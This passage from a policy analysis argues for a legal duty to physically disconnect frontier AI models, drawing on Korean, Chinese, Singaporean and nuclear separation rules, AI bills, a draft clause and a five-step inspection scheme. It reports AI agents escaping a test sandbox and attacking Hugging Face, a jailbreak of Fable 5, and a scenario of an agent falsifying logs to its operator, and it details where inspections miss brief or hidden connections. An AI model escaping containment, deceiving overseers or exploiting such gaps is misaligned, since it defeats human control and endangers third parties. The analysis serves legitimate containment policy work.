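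The pause lasted about a month. The Korea Times' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) reports that by 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents, in which more than 473,000 records were exposed and at least 1 billion won (about $0.7 million) was stolen. Two days later, Lee announced a task force to plan a replacement for network separation by the first quarter of 2027. The best-prepared firms would be exempted from the rule first. The regulator also named 13 firms for the delayed second round, including Kakao Pay, which had been fined for breaking the rule five years earlier. KB Kookmin Bank, which had just lost the data of 2,091 customers, was not among them.

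The plan is still in place. Báo Mới's *Hàn Quốc xây dựng mô hình 'AI chống AI'* reports that the regulator wants to make the temporary exemption for security work permanent and to check about 580 institutions for weaknesses by the end of the year. On 1 December the regulator also proposed wider exceptions for AI and blockchain services, according to a summary on the aggregator HeadTopics.

Nothing in the published accounts connects the exemptions to the breaches, although Shinhan and Hana, another of the affected banks, were both in the first round of exemptions. The attackers reportedly got into Shinhan through a service for outside agents, which had to be reachable from the internet whether or not the bank was also using AI.

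The attacks are also poor evidence that separation had failed. At the seven firms in the first wave, the attackers apparently did not gain control of customers' accounts. That could be because the core systems were well separated from the exposed ones, or because the attackers only wanted personal data to sell or to use in telephone scams. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told The Korea Times that separation had helped stop intrusions from spreading to critical systems. He would keep it but make it stricter for more important systems. This seems wiser than abolishing it, because a bank can let an AI model search its code for flaws without connecting the server that moves its customers' money.

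The rule did not stop insiders. In January 2014, after regulators had announced it, the public learned that a contractor's employee had taken customer data from three card companies. The rule also does not directly stop malware that spreads through a firm's own update system, as happened in 2013, though it makes that system harder for an attacker to reach.

### China and Singapore

China's rule for state secrets is the simplest. State Secrecy Bureau regulations from 2000 prohibit systems involving state secrets from connecting, directly or indirectly, to the internet or any other public network, and require physical isolation. The rule covers anyone who keeps state secrets on a computer, whether a ministry, a university laboratory or a private defence contractor. Secrecy officials must inspect a system before it goes into use.

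Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, as revised in 2010, someone who connects a classified computer to the internet can face disciplinary action, or prosecution in serious cases, even if nothing leaks. The 2024 revision prohibits connections made without the protective measures that secrecy standards require, which seems to allow approved connections.

China has not published figures showing whether isolation has reduced leaks, but its authorities publicise individual cases as warnings. In a typical case, an official used the same USB drive on secret and ordinary computers, or photographed a document and sent it through a messaging app.

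Singapore's policy applies only to government staff. In June 2016 the government announced that it would take about 100,000 civil servants' computers off the internet by May 2017. Employees could still browse on separate terminals or on their own phones, which had no access to government email. Critics expected staff to forward work to less well protected private email accounts, but there seems to be no public count of how often they did.

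The most useful evidence comes from SingHealth, a public healthcare group that the policy did not cover. In 2018 attackers stole the personal data of 1.5 million of its patients. Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said that the hospitals should have separated their computers from the internet, as the civil service had done, and that this would have disrupted the attack. He was defending his own government's policy, but the claim is plausible because the attackers got in through a workstation with internet access and controlled their malware from outside. The hospitals then cut their staff off from the internet, which slowed some of their work. The health ministry later tested virtual browsers, which open websites on a separate server and show staff only the image.

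| | US nuclear plants | South Korean finance | Chinese state secrets | Singapore's civil service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Licensed plant operators | Banks, insurers, payment companies and others | Anyone holding state secrets on a computer | Government staff |
| What separation means | Left to the operator, often an air gap or one-way link | Physical for IT-room systems, physical or logical for office computers | Physical isolation | No internet on work computers |
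| Method or result | Result | Method, moving towards result | Method | Method |
| Exceptions | Other methods allowed if they meet the standard | Remote work, cloud software, AI for security | Apparently some approved links | Separate terminals and personal devices |
| Who inspects | NRC | Financial Supervisory Service | Secrecy authorities | The government itself |
| Cost of a breach | Large daily fines, possible loss of licence | Mostly small fines so far | Discipline or prosecution of individuals | Internal discipline |

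### What carries over to AI

The nuclear design would be dangerous if an AI developer copied it unchanged. A one-way outward link suits a reactor because the worst outcome there is that an outsider sends it a command, which the link blocks. But the same link could carry a model's weights out. A developer worried about theft would have to reverse the link or strictly limit what it carries.

All four rules also assume that the protected system will not try to get out. An employee may be careless or corrupt, and malware may arrive on a drive, but a reactor's control computer does not look for flaws in its own firewall. Under the South Korean rule, an inspector could check that an employee had two computers and that no cable joined the networks. That check would be little evidence that the same setup could contain a room full of AI agents able to attack the machines around them or talk a technician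 into helping. The 2013 attack is a warning because the malware spread through a system that every office computer trusted. OpenAI's package store was in a similar position in 2026.

Nuclear regulators know where every reactor is, and South Korea's financial regulator can list the institutions it wants to check. Reactors also change little over decades, but a developer can copy an AI model to another data centre in an afternoon and replace it within months. The NRC took seven years to answer one petition about which computers its rule covered. If a dispute over an AI model took that long, several newer generations of models would be out before it ended.

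Some features of these rules would transfer well to AI. The NRC requires operators to assess each change to a protected computer before they make it, and a similar check might have caught the DNS setting that let an OpenAI agent get online in September 2026. China punishes a forbidden connection even if nothing leaks. That would suit AI too, because a developer may not notice at first that an agent has used an open route. But punishing mainly individual employees would give them a reason to hide their mistakes, so it would be better to fine the company and protect staff who report a problem.

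South Korea's one-year exemptions are also worth copying. Each covers a single purpose, requires the firm to report what it learns, and expires, unlike the default in the scientists' open letter. The fines are too small to be worth copying. A $60,000 penalty might embarrass a payments company, but a large AI developer would lose more by delaying a training run for an hour.

The South Korean exemptions also depend on online access to AI models, which the open letter would restrict. A bank can't connect its servers to Claude or GPT if those models are air-gapped. A large bank might persuade the developer of an air-gapped model to examine the bank's code or install a copy of the model there, but most of the 580 institutions on the regulator's list probably could not.

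## Writing the requirement into AI law

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a developer to disconnect a model. They require large developers to assess severe risks, protect model weights and report serious failures, but mostly let them choose how. One American bill would let the government order a company to disconnect a model in an emergency. A permanent requirement would need new legislation, and if it were carelessly worded, a company could comply by changing a software setting.

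### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks and give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. An air gap would satisfy the cybersecurity duty, but a well-run firewall might also be enough.

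A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply, and it is the EU text that comes closest to requiring containment. It treats a model that copies its own weights out as an insider threat. The safeguards it recommends include sandboxes, the kind of arrangement that failed at OpenAI.

The Act is unclear about models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, while Article 3(11) counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. A developer could describe months of internal use as research. The code narrows this gap by asking signatories to assess risks over a model's whole life, but a company can decline to sign.

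California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is clearer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes risks from tests inside the company.

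The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define the word. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in its July test, which sounds extensive, but the company could have argued that testing a model does not count as using it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper reviewed it before the state had finalised the text, and found that it imposed much the same duties as California's law and left the same word undefined. The act would also require developers to register and to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

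All these laws deal with theft of model weights more directly than with containment. An agent can attack a hospital without copying its weights anywhere, so a developer could protect its weights perfectly while its agents were loose on the internet. As far as the public knows, OpenAI's agents took no weights when they attacked Hugging Face.

However, a developer can make disconnection legally binding on itself. If it wrote into its California framework that it air-gaps all hacking tests, running a connected test would break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI could give its October policy legal force in this way. But a developer could later remove the promise by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days.

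### Bills and promises after the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January will need to be reintroduced, and President Trump can still veto any that the new Congress passes.

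The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Like California's law, it would require large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework would have to cover the security of "nonpublic model weights" and the decision whether to use a model internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days.

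The Under Secretary could try to use that power to require disconnection. But the bill does not mention disconnection, and a developer would argue that a power to say what a safety plan must address does not include a power to decide how a data centre is wired.

The bill's emergency powers are better suited to requiring an air gap. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, including use through "particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could also make a restriction depend on whether the developer has put specified security measures in place. The Secretary could therefore forbid a company to run a model on any machine connected, directly or indirectly, to an outside network.

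To do so, the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face probably did far less harm than that, so the Secretary would have to argue that the next one might be much worse. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Such orders would work in a crisis, but not as a default rule for every new model.

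The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. She published an outline on 19 November, but there was still no full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

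Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, addresses containment more directly. It would have NIST write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and MeriTalk reports that the listed risks include autonomous agents escaping secure testing environments. Cantwell proposes testing and independent audits before release. She does not say that developers should disconnect anything, but NIST could include disconnection in the standards. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described her plan as a framework, not a bill.

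Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a different bill. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

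The duty of care might cover a badly isolated test, but the power to block releases would come too late to prevent an escape during testing. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and Crowell & Moring's November review of frontier safety bills omits the draft. Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those terms requires an air gap, and no court could enforce a term that did. The elections did not change the accord, because Congress had no part in it.

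| Measure | Securing the weights | Containing the model | Tests and internal use | Status after the elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Adequate cybersecurity | Risk assessment, with sandboxes among the code's safeguards | Unclear | In force, though the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developer follows its own published plan | Plan must cover models that get around oversight | Covered, but "extensively" is undefined | In force |
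| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Published plan with federal minimum requirements | Emergency orders | Covered | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| Cantwell's framework | Left to future standards | Standards on agents escaping tests | Testing before release | Outline only |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Unpublished | Power to block a release | Unpublished | No public text |
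| White House accord | Left to internal controls | Left to internal controls | Left to internal controls | Signed, voluntary |

### The export-control action against Anthropic

The US government has already cut off users' access to AI models without any AI statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic that it needed a licence before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. On Spencer Fane's account, the order was narrower than the worldwide ban SecureWorld had described, but a worldwide shutdown was the only practical way to obey it.

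The bureau used an "is informed" letter, a formal notice to a company that one of its products is subject to export controls. The letter needs no public consultation, so the bureau could act quickly. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write attack code. Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do the same. The department withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. In return, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and agreed to give the government access to new models before release. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic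 broke its commitments, but it did not define criteria for doing so.

Export control takes effect quickly, but it governs who may have a model, not what the model can reach. A sealed laboratory with one foreign engineer would have needed a licence under the June letter. Anthropic could have kept the models online for verified Americans without a licence, and an agent working for those customers could still have attacked a hospital.

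The department could make isolation a condition of a licence. The condition would bind only the company that applied, and a court might doubt that an export law can govern a test involving no foreigners. It would also fit poorly with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter. The order sets up voluntary reviews of new models and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 3 August, five senators asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use and how a company could contest a restriction.

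### The main drafting choices

A law can prescribe a method, as South Korea's banking rule does, or a result, as the American nuclear rule does. A required result, such as "no covered model may reach an outside network", would let developers adopt better technology, but an inspector can't easily tell whether a system meets it until something escapes. OpenAI, for example, thought its July sandbox achieved this result. A fixed method is easier to check, because an inspector can look for cables and radio equipment, but the law may keep requiring it after better methods exist.

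A sensible compromise would make physical disconnection the default and let a developer apply to use an alternative. The developer would have to prove that the alternative could withstand skilled attackers, including AI agents like those OpenAI used to attack its own boundary. This would also give the open letter's "short term" an end point, because a developer could reconnect its model once the alternative had passed the test.

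The definition should describe the physical arrangement rather than rely on words such as "air-gapped", "isolated" or "offline", which companies already apply to software settings. The open letter's phrase "disconnecting from the internet" is also too loose. The definition should cover wireless links, the management network and the supporting services that record activity or check logins, since OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every such service.

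Lawmakers who want to cover dangerous small models can't just reuse an existing compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act applies above 10²⁶ operations. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 16 times as much training compute to reach that threshold. A biology model with 10 billion weights, trained on a trillion units of genetic sequence, would need about 1,700 times as much, and might also be too specialised to count as a "foundation model". The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it as training methods improve. To cover such models, a disconnection rule would therefore need a second trigger, based on what the developer built the model to do.

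Definitions of deployment can also leave out the most important stage, the period before a model's release. Kwon and Casper criticise a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, because it would be enforced only once a model leaves "the custody of the developer". Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so the developer would not yet have to publish its report on the model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, excludes incidents during structured testing. The July escape happened during such a test.

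It would be better for the requirement to start when a developer first lets a model run commands. That would cover tests and the later stages of training, in which OpenAI's agents first got out. It would leave out the long early stage in which a model only learns to predict text and has no tools for an attack. Developers could run this stage in ordinary data centres, which would reduce the cost that worries Adler, the former OpenAI safety head. The weights would still need protection from theft, but other duties can cover that.

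The law should specify what may cross the boundary and who must approve it. Limits on the amount of outgoing data will differ between facilities, so they belong in regulations.

Emergency exceptions can be narrow, because staff can carry in an urgent software repair by hand. A stronger case for an exception would be a cyberattack that had shut down several hospitals, where a connected model might help restore them. Someone outside the company should have to approve the connection, and the approval should expire automatically, but a developer should never need permission to disconnect.

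Developers often rent computers or send models to outside testers, so the duty has to apply to whoever runs the model as well as to its developer. Otherwise a developer could blame its contractor for a live connection, and the contractor might have no legal duty. The law should also state that it covers foreign sites. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress says otherwise, so a company could avoid a law that didn't mention foreign sites by running its tests abroad.

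### A model clause

A clause that followed these choices might read:

1. **Duty.** A developer must keep a covered model disconnected from the time the model can first run commands until the regulator approves a connection.
2. **Meaning of disconnected.** A model is disconnected only if no wired or wireless path joins the machines that store, run, manage or monitor it to equipment outside a registered boundary. Software settings and encryption do not remove a path.
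3. **Crossings.** Staff may carry inspected media across the boundary if two authorised people approve. Inspected data may also enter through a link whose hardware cannot send signals outward.
4. **Covered models.** This clause covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that a developer trains or modifies mainly for hacking or for designing pathogens.
5. **Approval.** The regulator may approve a connection if independent tests place the model below published danger thresholds, or if the developer proves that another form of containment withstands attack.
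6. **Emergencies.** The regulator may approve a connection for up to 72 hours to prevent death or serious injury.
7. **Responsibility.** This clause applies at every site, in any country, and to anyone who runs the model on the developer's behalf.

OpenAI's July sandbox would have broken this clause. Its cloud computers had a physical route to the internet through the package store, and the settings meant to block that route don't count under paragraph 2. The training environment OpenAI announced in October would fail too, because it still has outside links for logging and authentication. OpenAI would have to move those services inside the boundary or persuade the regulator, under paragraph 5, that its defences were good enough. A sandbox inside a disconnected building would comply.

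The clause is stricter than the SL5 standard on networks that span several sites. Encrypted links over a telephone company's fibre would violate paragraph 2, so a developer with offices in two cities would need approval for the link between them. That may be too strict for an ordinary research network, but it prevents a company from calling any encrypted connection an air gap.

An inward one-way link complies only if its hardware cannot transmit outward, so a network card that only software stops from transmitting does not comply. Outward links are forbidden because they could carry the weights out. RAND's inference facility, which uses diodes in both directions, would therefore need approval, though its developer would have a strong case. The clause does not cover dangerous answers from the model, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need separate rules on users and reviewers.

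The clause is weakest on downloaded open-weight models. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a connected workstation has not developed it and is not running it for Z.ai, so the duty does not apply to them. Extending the duty to everyone who runs a covered model would restrict security teams such as Hugging Face's, which used an open-weight model to defend the company. Nobody could enforce the wider duty either, because that would mean checking millions of private computers. The duty would cover a firm that retrained a downloaded model for hacking if the law counted the firm as the developer of the new version.

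Paragraph 1 would also prevent American developers from publishing a covered model's weights before the regulator approved a connection, because uploading them would put a copy on a connected server. A clause about how companies run their models would therefore also delay publication, and American courts treat restrictions on publication differently from restrictions on operation.

### Challenges in American courts

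Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the lawsuits that rules on dangerous AI might face in the United States. They focus on "approval regulation", in which a developer needs the government's permission to train or release a model. They compare it with nuclear reactor licensing and suggest that air-gapping could be one of the safety features a licence requires.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a fairly weak basis for challenging an air-gap requirement. Mark and Scher argue that it probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect model weights, which instruct a machine and mean nothing to a human reader.

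Mark and Scher's main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him because he was using the source code to communicate ideas. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a computer reads, and Mark and Scher consider model weights more like object code. But they stress that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. Other courts have held that code can be both functional and expressive, and that it is protected only as expression.

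Users might have a better case than developers. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with a language model as their own protected speech, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Disconnecting a public assistant would take it away from millions of people who use it to write and learn. A court would probably object much less to a rule that kept an unreleased model offline during a hacking test, because the public has no access to that model. This difference is a legal reason to end the duty when a model passes its tests, as paragraph 5 does.

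Agency authority is a bigger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that based an air-gap rule on export law, or on a general power over safety plans, would have a weak legal case. A statute that explicitly required disconnection would remove most of this risk.

Mark and Scher also worry that agencies write rules too slowly for AI. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for new regulations, which would be quick for a government, but open-weight models might catch up with today's best hacking models in about that time. Congress could reduce the problem by defining disconnection in the statute, since that definition should rarely need changing, and leaving only the danger thresholds to the agency.

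Due process requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher expect few problems here but advise lawmakers to say exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the Fifth places a similar duty on the federal government.

A rule that keeps new models offline until the regulator approves them should be easier to defend than an order like the one Anthropic received in June, because a developer that has never had permission to connect its model has less to lose than one with paying customers. The developer would still need written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. For emergency orders, the FRONTIER Act provides a hearing at which the government must justify the order, followed by review in a federal court in Washington.

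States could act before Congress does, but it is unclear how far they can go. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement saying that federal rules override some of these laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws. The courts have not settled the dispute.

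An act of Congress could override state law much more securely. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state air-gap requirement falls outside these areas, so it might survive, although a developer could argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme. Trahan's November outline would keep any state law that protects people more than the federal one, which would make the state's position much stronger.

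A state would also have trouble regulating facilities elsewhere. California could require an air gap at a laboratory in San Francisco, but the developer might run the model in Texas without one. Whether California could punish the developer for that would depend partly on how much of the work the developer's San Francisco staff directed.

### Running a model and publishing its weights

A rule about how a company runs a model restricts what the company does with its own machines, much as a fire code does. But a rule against publishing weights restricts what the company may tell or give to others, so a court would examine it as a possible prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on releasing a model as an administrative prior restraint, like a permit system, and to allow them if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland*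 (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such systems to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a court, and to put the burden of proof on the censor.

A ban on publishing research, such as a professor's explanation of how to train a hacking model, would be much harder to defend than a ban on a company releasing such a model. Mark and Scher consider a ban on publication a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

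The law on weights themselves is unsettled. A company that publishes a model for customers to run looks like a manufacturer distributing a tool. A university group that publishes one for others to examine looks more like the mathematician in *Bernstein*, even though the file is just as unreadable. If courts protected only the university's release, a company could present its own as research.

Existing and proposed rules mostly do not address how to contain a model whose weights are public. US export controls generally exempt technology that is already public. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to protect only nonpublic weights, and treats a release of weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a published risk assessment. An emergency order could block a release in advance. After a release, the order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer,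 but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded the file.

A waiting period would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, especially if it ended automatically unless the government went to court. But the Supreme Court has insisted that such delays be brief. Three extra months might be enough for software makers to fix the flaws a model had found, but might also be longer than a court would accept.

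## Inspecting and enforcing disconnection

A law that requires disconnection needs someone to check compliance, because a developer can be mistaken about its own network. Anthropic believed its hacking tests were offline. It found three breaches going back to April only when it reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's escape became public, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. If an inspector had asked in May whether the tests were isolated, Anthropic would probably have answered honestly but incorrectly that they were.

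### An inspection in five steps

An inspection starts with finding every site and every copy of the model. The inspector compares the developer's list with outside records, such as chip makers' deliveries, electricity bills, leases and contracts with cloud companies. At each site, staff can compute the fingerprint of every large file and compare it with the model's. A compressed or retrained copy has a different fingerprint, so the inspector should also ask about any unexplained file larger than a few gigabytes.

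If the developer's list of sites agrees with outside records, the developer has probably declared its large sites. An inspector cannot prove that no other copy of the model exists, because a terabyte of weights fits on one drive. A company's signed statement is weaker evidence, because it covers only the copies its managers know about and will admit to. Employees and contractors may know of others, so the inspector should interview some of them in private.

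The inspector then compares the network plan with the building. It is best to start at the outer wall, where every cable has to enter, and follow each one to the equipment at its end. Telephone companies can list the lines they have sold to that address, which may include one that the plan leaves out. The cooling system, generators and door locks also need to be checked for outside connections, because their suppliers may monitor them remotely.

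Radio links are harder to find. A scanner detects devices only while they are transmitting, and would probably miss a mobile modem that transmits once a day, so someone has to open the machines. As with deliveries of chips, opening only a random sample can miss a rare device. A sample of 299 servers has a 95% chance of finding a Wi-Fi chip that is in 1% of servers, but only a 6% chance of finding a single modem hidden among 5,000 servers. The inspector can partly make up for this by measuring how well the walls block radio signals, which covers every machine in the room.

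At this stage, inspectors verify the disconnection by tracing cables and opening machines, because the company's own diagram shows only what its engineers intended to build.

The inspector should next check the log of files, equipment and people crossing the air gap. She picks some entries and looks for the file, disk or visitor they describe. Then she picks files and equipment inside the facility and looks for the entries recording their approval, to find any crossing that nobody logged. Door records and the serial numbers of destroyed drives help, especially if different people keep them.

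A log does not by itself prove that its entries are true. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which an agent gives its operator falsified logs while it spends weeks breaking into other organisations. The facility should therefore keep its crossing log on paper or on a machine the model cannot reach.

After checking the cables and logs, the inspector should test whether a message can get out. Staff run a harmless program on the machines that hold the model, and it tries every ordinary route, including web requests, software downloads and DNS lookups. Each attempt carries a unique code, and the inspector watches for the codes on equipment outside. If any code arrives, it proves that a connection exists. If none arrives, she knows only that those routes were closed at the time, so this test cannot replace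 the cable check. For a one-way link, an engineer should also try to send signals in the direction the link is meant to block.

The inspector can also test how staff respond. She can plug an unapproved device into an internal port and time how long they take to notice, then order a practice shutdown, since a written emergency plan can't show whether the shutdown works. A drill might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before 20 September, when staff had to end the training run by hand.

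The last step is to repeat the inspection, because an air gap may be gone a day later. A technician can plug in a cable in seconds, and a replacement switch may contain a wireless chip. A company that expects an inspection can also remove a forbidden link the night before.

Surprise visits are unlikely to catch a brief connection. If a link exists for two days in a year, four visits on random days have about a 2% chance of catching it, and 52 visits have only about a 25% chance. Numbered seals on unused ports and equipment cabinets improve the odds, because an inspector who arrives months later can still see that someone broke one. Cameras fixed on the cable entrances can also keep a record between visits. The developer should have to give notice before changing any cabling, network equipment or supporting service, and the inspector should then repeat the inspection steps that the change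 affects.

### Who could inspect

Government inspectors can have the legal power to enter a building and penalise its owner, as they do at American nuclear plants, but few agencies employ people who understand AI data centres. The NSA has skilled network engineers. A bill from Senator Warner, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to submit to NSA review and penalise those that refused, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). This would replace the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use the most dangerous hacking models itself.

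Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require frontier AI developers to undergo independent safety audits, which private auditors will conduct. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It covers developers above the same revenue and compute thresholds as California's SB 53. Once the law takes effect, they must file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois.

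From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

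The auditor may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, which should include a network plan. But the law does not mention opening server cabinets or testing a network boundary, and it does not require an air gap. An auditor would have a clear reason to trace cables only if the developer had promised disconnection in its framework.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California from 1 January 2029 to register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations"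 with state credentials.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A developer can still skip the audit and assess itself, though an audit may reduce its legal liability for harm. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, so auditors may have to register sooner. In the order, he also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies.

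The federal FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's original version might also displace the Illinois audits. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

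Embedded evaluators would be in the building between inspections. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) compare such auditors to the compliance monitors inside financial firms, and think the idea would take significant effort to put into practice.

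An evaluator who works on site can see a contractor arrive with a new switch and ask about it the same day. But someone hired to test models may not recognise a forbidden cable, and may be reluctant to report staff they have worked with for a year. A company that admitted evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. The external auditor in the White House accord has the same weakness, because the accord is also voluntary.

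It would make sense to divide the work among these people. Embedded evaluators could watch for changes, and a licensed auditor with network engineers could do the full inspection each year. Government staff should make the surprise visits and impose the penalties, because a private auditor can't force a company to let it in.

### Trade secrets and classified sites

Developers will worry that inspectors could learn their trade secrets. Illinois lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require them to read documents on its premises. The developer can also redact the published report, though it must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. These limits are fairly harmless for inspections of disconnection. An inspector needs to see cables, ports and logs, and staff can cover the screens that show training methods. She also needs to write down serial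 numbers to check them next year, but her notes can stay in a safe at the site.

Inspection findings also need protection, because a spy could use a list of a facility's weak points. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes held by the state from freedom of information requests. The public would lose little if a regulator published only the date of each inspection, its general scope and whether the site passed.

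Inspectors are themselves a security risk. A spy agency that recruited one could reach several developers' facilities, and an infected testing device could carry malware into all of them. The site should escort inspectors like any other visitors and keep the equipment they bring in, so that it cannot carry anything out. But a company that supplied the testing equipment itself could rig it. To guard against both malware and rigging, the inspector could bring two identical devices, let the company choose one to examine, and use the other for the test.

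Ordinary auditors cannot enter a classified facility, so the government would need cleared inspectors from an agency that does not use the model. State law is little help here because the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### What should happen after a breach

When somebody finds a forbidden connection, staff should cut it immediately and preserve the logs, the model and the equipment as evidence. They also need to tell the regulator, but most reporting duties in current laws start too late to cover a broken air gap. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

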